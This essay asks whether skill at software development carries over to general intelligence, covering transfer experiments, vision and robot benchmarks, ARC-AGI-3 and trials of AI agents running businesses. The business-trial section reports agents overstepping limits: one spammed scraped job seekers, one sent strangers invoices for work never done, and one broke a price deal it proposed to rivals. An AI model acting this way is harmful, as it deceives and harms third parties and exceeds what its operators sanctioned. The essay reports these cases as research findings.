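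Practice raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of about 41 points in the environment where it practiced and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Practice with the search engine transferred better, raising the larger model's score in the online shop from 28.6% to 47.1%. The model had learned to search for a few key details instead of typing in the whole request, which works in both places.

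By contrast, practice in the grid world lowered the score in the shop to 10.3%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step. According to Xi and colleagues, the model came to depend on this list and then chose badly in an environment that didn't provide one. A coding agent could similarly come to depend on error messages, which it wouldn't get when working on a contract or treating a patient.

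The models were tiny compared with Kimi K2.7 Code, and the environments were much simpler than a software project. Larger models may learn habits that are less specific to one environment. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in all of them, so a developer who wants a widely capable agent could train on a mixture instead of relying on transfer.

### Habits carry over, knowledge mostly doesn't

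These results conflict less than they seem to if practice mainly changes how a model approaches a task. Habits such as rereading the request, testing edge cases and presenting the answer as instructed help in many fields, but practice on the coding tasks can't teach facts about medicine or finance that those tasks don't contain.

This would explain why Llama got much better at following format instructions while its exam score barely changed, and why the long agent tasks showed larger benefits than most of the short questions. An agent that takes 100 steps has many chances to miss a requirement, and better habits can prevent the mistake each time. Habits matter less when a model answers a question about drug doses in one go, because the answer depends on whether it has learned the dose.

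Bad habits can carry over too. The base model in Li and colleagues' study used the rigid format of programming answers in mathematics, and the agent from the grid world kept acting as if there would be a list of actions. Training on code should therefore help with other kinds of work that call for similar habits, and it may hurt performance on those that don't.

Given the 60-page lease with three contradictory clauses, a model with good habits from software might list every clause about repairs, compare them and find the contradiction. It might still not know that one of the clauses is void under local law. Access to the statute could solve that problem if the model knows to look for it. Good habits and well-chosen documents might therefore be enough for some professional work, but other work depends on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how a particular judge tends to react.

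The evidence for this account is uneven. Several research groups found flat or falling scores on knowledge questions, but the detailed evidence about habits comes from one company, which drew its examples largely from its own successes. The results also don't fit either extreme explanation of the general factor. If a single ability lay behind everything, practice on code should have raised the scores in law and finance, and if every ability were separate, practice on office work shouldn't have changed how a model repairs software.

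Kant said Poolside's new model was good at research tasks it had never trained for, but habits carried over from coding could also explain this. Research at a computer has a lot in common with programming, and the model may already have known the subject from pretraining. Comparing the model with a copy that hadn't practised on code would have given better evidence of a general gain.

### An experiment that could settle it

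Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare office tasks with an equal amount of software training. That comparison, run in the other direction, is the core of the experiment that Poolside's argument needs. Researchers could start with one capable model, teach it the answer formats for all the later tests, and then make five copies:

| Copy | Further training | Reason for including it |
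|---|---|---|
| A | None | Gives the starting level |
| B | Long coding tasks | Tests the claim itself |
| C | Long legal tasks, without code or a terminal | Shows how much direct practice would achieve |
| D | The same coding tasks as B, with random rewards | Shows whether the rewards matter or just the extra training |
| E | Short programming puzzles | Shows whether the benefit comes from code or from long jobs |

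Copies B to E would get the same amount of compute. B and C would also need tasks of similar length and difficulty, so that neither had more chances to learn from its successes. No copy should imitate another model's work, because it could pick up that model's habits.

The main test would be legal work that none of the copies had practised, such as checking an unfamiliar kind of contract. Lawyers would mark the results without knowing which copy had produced them. Each task would come in two versions, one with all the relevant statutes and one without. If practice on code teaches habits, B should beat A by a clear margin with the statutes and by much less without them. If it teaches something more general, B should do better in both versions and learn an unfamiliar set of rules from fewer examples.

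A simple ratio would show how good a substitute code is for direct practice:

transfer ratio = (B's score − A's score) / (C's score − A's score)

Suppose a model scores 40% on legal tasks, 44% after practice on code, and 50% after the same amount of legal practice instead. The ratio of the gain from code to the gain from legal practice is then 0.4. Practice on code could still be the less expensive way to improve legal scores if coding tasks cost a tenth as much to make as legal ones. If the ratio were near zero, a company would have to build legal tasks however good its coding model became.

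Researchers should measure the ratio several times during training, because it may fall. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points at step 100 to 4.7 at step 1,200, while its loss in other fields grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points. If training on code follows the same pattern, most of the wider benefit might come early, and further training might make the model increasingly specialized.

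The test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 tasks for each copy, or fewer if all the copies attempt the same tasks, while SWE-Marathon has 20. They would also have to repeat the training from different random starts and with more than one model, because the same programming problems affected the two versions of Qwen so differently. They would need to test medicine and planning separately, since a model might improve in law only because contracts resemble programs.

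## How much do the missing body and senses matter?

Law, like software development, is mostly reading, writing and reasoning. Even a high transfer ratio between the two would be weak evidence of transfer to nursing, cooking or mending a roof. People do that work with their eyes and hands, which a model can learn to program without.

One serious objection is that software development leaves out perception and movement, which make up most of what a brain does. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and much of the rest handles sight, touch and hearing. Animals evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have been programming computers for about eighty years. A machine that masters programming may therefore have copied only a small, recent part of intelligence and skipped the part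 that was hardest to evolve.

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could play board games like an adult but couldn't see or walk like a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The skills people find easiest are the ones their ancestors needed to survive, which aren't always the simplest, and chess seems hard because nobody's survival depended on it.

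A lack of data makes the problem worse. The internet is full of code but has few useful instructions for moving a robot's fingers, because people can fold shirts without being able to explain how.

### What LeCun and Li argue

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models' skill at coding makes it a misleading guide to general intelligence. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says the models do well at code and mathematics because in those fields the manipulation of symbols is "the substrate of reasoning". Kitchens and chemical plants don't come already described in symbols. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on their hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. LeCun argues that training a model to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on such details. He wants models to learn a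 simplified description of a scene, predict how an action would change that description, and plan by searching for actions with good results.

LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has received roughly as much data through sight alone as there is in all the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If each eye has a million nerve fibres and each fibre carries one byte a second, the total is about 10¹⁴ bytes.

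The comparison is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of those bytes add little. A child born blind receives none of them but still grows up intelligent. LeCun also overstates his case when he says that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 93% of the outputs of short program runs without running the programs. But program outputs are symbols, and LeCun's case is strongest for predictions about the physical world.

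LeCun has a commercial interest in the argument. His company, AMI Labs, works on the alternative and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so the dispute is about what they must learn from.

Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, an early and influential collection of labelled pictures, argues more broadly in *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that spatial intelligence is the scaffolding of human cognition and drives reasoning and planning "even on the most abstract topics". One of Li's examples is the discovery of DNA's structure, which Watson and Crick worked out by moving metal plates around until they fitted. But the shape of a molecule is a spatial problem, so the example is little evidence that spatial intelligence matters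 for contracts or payroll. Li's company, World Labs, sells software that generates three-dimensional scenes.

### Picture puzzles that children can solve

Li wrote in November 2025 that leading models rarely did better than chance at judging distance, orientation and size. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), published two months later, broadly supported this. It contains 388 picture puzzles that require almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or counting the blocks in a stack. Adults scored 94.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 49.7% and GPT-5.2 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, the lowest of the six commercial models in the main comparison, though its time horizon on METR's software tasks was about twice GPT-5's. On a set of 20 puzzles that children also tried, most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old.

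In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words and switched lines where two crossed. Chen and colleagues suspect that models lose the exact shape of things when describing them in words. *KidVis* (2026) found a similar gap on other simple visual tasks. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, while GPT-5 averaged 67.3.

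Newer models see much better. In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had answered correctly on their own. These are some of the results for two OpenAI models, counting a question as solved if any of three attempts was right:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
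| Recognizing mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Judging direction from another viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Reading exactly what a text says | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, none of which came from Google or Anthropic. Its average on a single attempt must have been lower, between 22% (if it never solved a question more than once in three tries) and 66%.

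One picture contains 106 rings of a certain colour, and GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. In another, a jagged speech bubble contains the meaningless word "cirto", and all four models in that comparison read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". They reported the word that their knowledge of language led them to expect.

These scores don't show how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy. The human annotators could also zoom in. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about using coding as a proxy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 28 points apart on this vision test but only about a point apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a buyer who relied on that coding test would have missed the difference in vision. The coding test is, however, nearly too easy to separate strong models.

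There is also strong evidence that language models can handle space to some extent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games on a coloured grid. The player has to discover the rules by acting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A program can pass such a grid to a model as numbers, so the model doesn't need to be good at reading images. Its remaining trouble with pictures may come more from getting information out of an image than from reasoning about it.

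### Can abstract thought do without a body?

Li's remark about abstract topics is close to embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. In the 1980s the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things through physical ones. For example, people talk about grasping an idea, prices rising or moving a meeting forward, and programmers talk about pushing data onto a stack or climbing a tree of folders. If this is how abstract thought works, a system that has never lifted or climbed anything might use such words without understanding them.

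GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this view. It scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but counts objects correctly in barely a quarter of Su and colleagues' questions. If abstract thought required good perception, no system should have that combination of scores. A defender of embodied cognition could reply that the model learned from text by people with bodies, whose experience shaped the language it uses. That may well be true, but it would mean that a learner can get the benefit of a body second-hand, which is all that Poolside's argument requires.

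Human intelligence can evidently develop without sight and hearing, or with very little movement. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to earn a degree and write books. Children born with spinal muscular atrophy may never walk or even sit unaided, but their intelligence is typically normal.

These cases don't show that intelligence could develop with no senses at all. Keller still had touch, and the breakthrough in her education came when her teacher ran water over one of her hands and spelled "water" into the other. A child who can't walk can watch a ball roll off a table, ask someone to fetch it and see what happens. Each had some experience of the world that didn't come through language. The cases refute the claim that intelligence requires an ordinary body, but they are consistent with LeCun's view that it requires some experience other than text.

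### How a language model controls a robot

Engineers often build a robot's control system by taking a model trained on pictures and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The result is called a vision-language-action model. *SACQ* (2026) divides it into four parts. If someone tells a robot to put a carrot on a plate, a vision encoder turns the camera image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and the instruction together, and an action head turns the result into a short series of movements. After the robot carries them out, the camera takes another picture.

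Some systems treat movements as words. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes OpenVLA, which is built on the language model Llama 2 and divides each direction of movement into small steps. If a gripper can move up to 5 cm to either side, a developer could divide that range into 100 steps of a millimetre, and the model would choose "step 73" the way it chooses the next word. Other systems, such as π0, add a separate network that produces smooth movements.

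This design can test Poolside's optimism. If reasoning in language is the hard part, a better language model should make a better robot, given the same recordings.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this with nine open models that process pictures and text. They attached the same simple action head to each model, adding less than 1% to its size, and trained them all the same way to imitate recorded movements. They tested the controllers in three simulators, on tasks such as picking up a spoon, stacking cubes or completing five household jobs in a row.

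Models that had already learned from pictures and text consistently controlled robots better than models trained from scratch. But a model's score on general tests poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. In some of the simulators, Kosmos-2, from 2023, did better than the newer and generally stronger Qwen2.5-VL. Extra training in skills that sound relevant, such as pointing at objects or estimating depth, didn't reliably help either. The vision encoder was the main weakness. Keeping it fixed during robot training hurt performance badly, while adjusting the language part mattered less. Teaching the encoder about movement beforehand improved the results.

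This is good evidence that general ability with pictures and text doesn't carry over smoothly to control. It is weaker evidence about today's best models, because nearly all the models studied had 10 billion parameters or fewer. One simulator also had only 24 attempts at each of four tasks, so small differences there could be luck. Nobody varied the models' coding ability, the comparison that would matter most for Poolside.

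Two later studies fit the pattern. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports success rates of about 97% on a simulated benchmark with a pretrained visual model, and 71% to 84% when the same model started from random values. The method also worked with DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, so the pretraining a robot needs doesn't have to involve language. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three models on real robots, and the bigger ones weren't always better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever managed to fold a shirt.

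### Robots in strange kitchens

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed that a machine should have to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Robots have made some progress towards this. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence sent robots controlled by π0.5, a successor to π0, into homes that were not in their training data, where they put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. They still sometimes failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles. Li said that same year that the most advanced robots could handle objects only in "highly constrained environments". That was a little harsh, but a robot that can't reliably open drawers can't work in a kitchen unsupervised.

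French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that LeCun told a 2026 conference there were still no domestic robots. He said language models were "completely useless" for signals such as industrial video. That is an exaggeration, since the robots in these studies use language models, but the language model is evidently not the part that most needs improvement. Meanwhile, coding agents have gone from fixing small bugs to doing work that takes people a week. Self-driving cars, the robots with by far the most practice, improved much more slowly than software agents in METR's comparison.

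Some of the delay comes from the cost of data. A coding company can copy its practice environments a million times at little cost. For robots, Gamble points out that the best recordings come from people steering them by remote control, so the number of recordings depends on how many robots and skilled operators a company has. Online video is plentiful but doesn't record which forces and joint movements produced the result. A controller trained on one robot arm often needs considerable adjustment before it works on another. The company Generalist has tried to get around these limits by training on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore during everyday tasks.

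### Will the other senses come easily?

Wang and colleagues at Poolside respond that language squeezes everything people see and feel into a narrow channel, so anyone who learns to use it well has to build rich internal models of objects and causes. After that, they say, adding a sense is "largely a matter of translating between representations", such as linking pictures to captions or plans to motor commands. They also argue that a model learns from grammar to handle parts within parts, which helps it reason about scenes, and that a model with this background needs far fewer examples of images or robot movements.

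The argument about examples has the most support. Zhang and colleagues found that pretraining helps, but their models had learned from pictures as well as text, so the benefit may not come from language. The success of DINOv2 suggests that pictures alone can provide much of that benefit.

The claim about translation is harder to accept, because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. The caption "A hand holding an egg" omits how hard the fingers press. The "cirto" mistake shows that a strong command of language can even interfere with seeing. The best general models also didn't make the best robot controllers, as they should have if adding a sense were mainly translation.

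Poolside could point to GPT-6 Astra, whose vision improved enormously in one generation. But OpenAI hasn't shown that better reasoning caused this, and it may have just trained the model on more images. A fair test would train one of two models to reason about code, then give both the same new visual or robotic data and see which learned faster. Until someone runs that test, Poolside's view is plausible for vision. It is much less likely to hold for movement, where data is scarce and robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training, a possibility discussed in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026).

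### Robots that run on written code

Coding skill can reach the physical world by another route. Instead of moving an arm itself, a model can write a program that does, as Google researchers showed in 2022. For a robot fetching a cup, the program might be:

```
cup = find("cup")
if cup is None:
    open_door("cupboard")
    cup = find("cup")
pick_up(cup)
```

A better programmer will write a better version of this program, one that might check that the cup is empty or look in the dishwasher before giving up. The habits that carried over between coding and office work, such as testing whether a step succeeded, would also help here.

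But the program is short only because `find` and `pick_up` hide the difficult part. Somebody has to supply a function that recognizes a cup behind a cereal box, and another that grips wet china firmly without breaking it. Engineers can write such functions in advance for a factory where every part arrives in the same position, but in a stranger's kitchen the functions need nearly all the abilities that are missing according to the objection. So this approach makes coding skill valuable in robotics, but coding skill still doesn't replace perception or dexterity.

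### Is physical skill part of general intelligence?

The simplest reply to the objection is to define general intelligence without the body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "any cognitive task", which Goldfeder and colleagues note seems to exclude walking. This is fair, since nobody calls a paralysed physicist unintelligent. But it removes only the need to move, because Hendrycks and colleagues include seeing and hearing among their ten domains.

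Reflection AI can rely on this reply because it has limited its goal to work on a computer. Poolside's founders have in mind "most economically valuable work", which includes a great deal of nursing, building and cleaning, so Poolside can't rely on it.

Poolside could find a better defence in LeCun's own paper. He and his co-authors argue that human intelligence isn't general at all, and that people specialise in the tasks they evolved to do. If so, balance and eyesight are just two more specialities, and a machine without them is no less general than a person who can't navigate by echoes like a bat. Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. By that standard, a coding model's present clumsiness matters less than how much practice it would need to learn a physical task such as folding a shirt, which for now seems to be a lot.

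The objection weakens the claim about demand more than the other three claims about software, at least if general intelligence includes sight or movement. Blind programmers write excellent software, which shows that neither intelligence nor programming requires sight. Models that can't count rings also write excellent software. If Poolside means only its "base intelligence" of reasoning and planning, the objection barely weakens the claim about demand.

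The measurement claim holds for text-based work, but a coding score is a poor guide to a model's vision and provides almost no information about its physical dexterity. The training claim has a similar limit. Practice on code may teach a robot's planner to check that a drawer is shut, but it contains no information about how a sticking drawer feels.

Lacking a body and senses barely weakens the instrument claim. An AI that can't see or move could still write the software that trains a robot to do both, though it would need recordings from real robots or people, and a way to check whether the robot had completed a task, such as opening a drawer.

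## Does software development test the choice of goals?

In nearly all the tests so far, a person had decided what the AI should do. A maintainer had chosen the bug, or a researcher had decided that the carrot should go on the plate. Choosing what is worth doing may be a large part of intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls it "a cornerstone of autonomy". If so, a system could become excellent at coding tasks without showing any sign of this part of intelligence.

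### Three meanings of "open-ended"

People call work open-ended for at least three reasons, and a calendar company would run into all of them.

A request may be vague, but a customer who asks for weekly meetings has something in mind, and the developer can clear up most doubts by asking.

A developer may have to find out what the goal is. Suppose a third of new customers give up on the calendar within two weeks and don't reply to emails, and nobody at the company knows why. A developer has to study what those customers did and try a few changes, and may discover that they couldn't import their old appointments.

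A software project may have no goal until someone sets one. A company that makes rota software for small offices could stay with them or start building for hospitals. The right choice depends partly on what its owners want the company to be, and they may change their minds after six months of working with three hospitals. They also have to decide when to stop adding features or close the product down.

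Coding benchmarks usually leave out the choice of goals. In SWE-bench the hidden tests fix the goal before the agent starts, and in ProgramBench the agent has a finished program to copy. The objection that coding doesn't test the choice of goals is therefore strong against these benchmarks, but much weaker against software development, which includes deciding what to build and for whom. However, managers make those decisions for many programmers, so an agent could replace those programmers without ever setting a goal.

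### Vague requests

Even the well-specified tasks in METR's tests vary in messiness, and agents did worse on the messier ones. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole than when it was graded by automatic tests. Similarly, maintainers later rejected about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

Part of the difference between a senior engineer and an assistant is that the engineer works out whether a task needs work that nobody asked for, while the assistant does what the request says. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang imagines asking an agent for a simple calculator and also getting automatic tests, crash reports and usage tracking. These additions would be absurd for a private script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the company planned to release the calculator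 to the public.

This is a real weakness, but it supports only a mild version of the objection, because the person who made the request still has a goal, and a longer description or a few questions might convey it. Messy tasks can also be hard for reasons other than vagueness, so METR's result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from working out what people want.

### Games without instructions

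ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether a player can work out a hidden goal. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

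The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level it is

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many moves as they did gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that finishes the first four at half human efficiency and fails the last scores 2.5 out of 15, or 17%.

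The foundation says that people can solve all the games. It had ten members of the public try each one and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. The median also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so an AI that matches it is doing as well as the median successful player.

In March the best model scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 Sol's family of models reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra all but completed the test in September, and its successor scored 100% in November. ARC Prize's standard set-up makes each model rely on notes that it chooses to keep. In the other set-up the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, using features that its developer built. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the newer standard scores:

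| Model | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the model needed 52% fewer moves per level than people on average. However, the best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt.

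Coding skill appears to help with tasks whose goals are hidden. When GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and then wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. A developer trying to find out why customers leave would work in much the same way. But coding scores can fail to reflect this ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra score nearly the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but are dozens of points apart on these games.

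Some of the rise may come from practice. The foundation believes that developers trained models, by accident or on purpose, on puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Someone could also make games that resemble the new ones. The foundation tried to prevent this by keeping the scored games secret and making them unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games alone should not be enough to score well.

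Discovering a goal is still different from setting one. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. But a designer has already decided what counts as winning, and the model's standing instructions include "Your goal is to win." The level ends when the model gets it right. The calendar company would get no such signal if it had been right to choose hospitals. ARC Prize says that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

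### Agents in business

Running a business comes closer to testing the choice of goals than software development does. The owner usually gives the agent one overall goal, to make money, but the agent has to decide what to sell, to whom, and when to give up on an idea.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark, built by the company Andon Labs, in which even that freedom is limited. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is its final bank balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version this summer with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. These models can evidently pursue one goal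 through thousands of small decisions, at least with simulated customers.

Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In one trial of Anthropic's Project Vend, at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a vending kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

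The models in that trial are now old, but newer ones have struggled too. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the model controlled a working phone app, a computer and $350, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The researchers admired its engineering, which included several sound changes to the code. But it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and the app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. The trial is a single run, but it separates programming skill from business skill unusually clearly.

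In a longer trial, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. The researchers cancelled all the invoices, which totalled $12,431.

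The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on November 30. Three leading models each invented and launched five businesses, including a shop for funeral programmes and a translation service. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents were not allowed to contact strangers uninvited, and they had to offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

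| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by Andon Labs' measure, although it sold nothing. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three. The measure rewards caution over such a short period, and Fable 5.2's 11 sales are probably a better sign of business sense than Astra's smaller loss.

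None of these trials included human founders working under the same conditions, and many good businesses lose money in their first three days. The results show that leading coding models can't yet turn their skill into profit quickly. They don't show whether a model would change its plans sensibly after six months, because no trial ran that long.

### Choosing an experiment and choosing an aim

Researchers choose both their aims and the experiments they use to pursue them. *TastyBench*, a project on measuring language models' research judgement, uses "tactical taste" to mean judgement in designing experiments and interpreting results. A model with good taste can learn more from the same amount of computing because it picks the right experiments to run.

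That takes judgement, since a good experiment is one whose result could change the researcher's mind. But somebody still has to choose the mountain.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to use less memory. If two researchers propose different ways to do this, the laboratory can test both and find out within days which saves more. But if one of them argues that the laboratory should make the model more reliable instead, measuring memory use can't settle the disagreement, and they have to agree on what both improvements are for.

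If they do agree, the difference shrinks. When the overall aim is a model that more hospitals will buy, choosing between memory and reliability is a choice of means, and sales will eventually show which was better. But this may take two years, and the sales could have come from a change in hospital budgets. Much of what people call choosing goals is choosing means under a broader goal, with slower and less reliable feedback. An AI that is good at choosing experiments may well become good at choosing these goals too, but it would have far fewer chances to practise.

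Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes a little closer to testing the choice of goals. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so even specialists in one small field agree only moderately about what is worth doing. A model that matched them perfectly would have learned their taste, but not necessarily which projects would turn out to be useful.

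A goal can be hard to pursue without a clear measure of success, even when someone else has set it. In METR's November tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and the staff found none of the tests useful. The models may have lacked a quick way to tell whether an idea was good.

### Learning on the job

A person who sets goals over months also has to remember how the last ones turned out. In AI research, continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its release. Today's models mostly work without it, by rereading their notes or recent history.

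An agent running a café in Stockholm shows how this can fail. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Andon Labs gave the agent $21,000 and told it to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the details. It handled the early jobs well, arranging electricity, advertising for staff on LinkedIn, and getting a permit for outdoor seating. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and tinned tomatoes for a menu that didn't use them. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late to have any on others. An Andon Labs researcher suspected that the model stopped taking old orders into account once they dropped out of its context window. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, including setup costs.

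Memory was a bottleneck in ARC-AGI-3 as well. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The model could evidently work out the rules, but had kept losing what it had learned. Better record-keeping could solve the same problem in a café.

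A file of notes may not be enough for a senior engineer's job. ezyang points out that an experienced engineer hired to lead a project lasting several years starts by reading documents, talking to people and taking on small tasks, and slowly learns how the company works. A machine couldn't do some of this learning any faster, because nobody knows how a feature will work out until customers have it. An engineer who has watched three launches fail may also come to sense trouble without being able to write down the signs, and the notes would miss that.

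Real software development tests the choice of goals thoroughly because a team lives with its own decisions for years. But even the coding benchmarks that run for weeks start each agent afresh.

### An argument that machines will never do it

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the gap is permanent. They think people, markets and conversations are complex systems, which keep changing in ways that mathematics can only partially model. A computer can only run mathematical models, so they conclude that it can't reproduce people's ability to respond sensibly to situations nobody has met before, which is what Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence.

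Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But someone who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, and almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing.

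Machine learning guarantees hold only if the situations in which a model is used come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human life, because human life is non-ergodic, and that good results on past data therefore don't guarantee anything about future performance.

The gambling example shows a weakness in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because the process is non-ergodic and yet anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can learn its rules exactly. Markets are hard to learn because their rules change, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, but then they need a separate argument that no machine can keep up with changing rules. They also say that the human brain responds well to such processes without any preparation. People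 run shops without an adequate mathematical model of the economy, so coping can't require a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore also assume that a machine could cope only by reproducing how a brain works.

Much of what they then say about benchmarks is right. They rely on OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, and are correct that contamination makes a score weaker evidence of ability. But their treatment of SWE-bench Pro is out of date. They contrast scores of about 23% on Pro with more than 70% on Verified, while admitting that Pro's tasks are harder. The best Pro score had already passed 80% three months before they published, so the contrast had disappeared, although Pro's broken tasks make that score unreliable too.

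Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail tests built from fresh material that developers can't train on because, in their view, models can't handle sequences that were absent from their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra had achieved a nearly perfect score on it a month earlier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, wasn't in any model's training data either.

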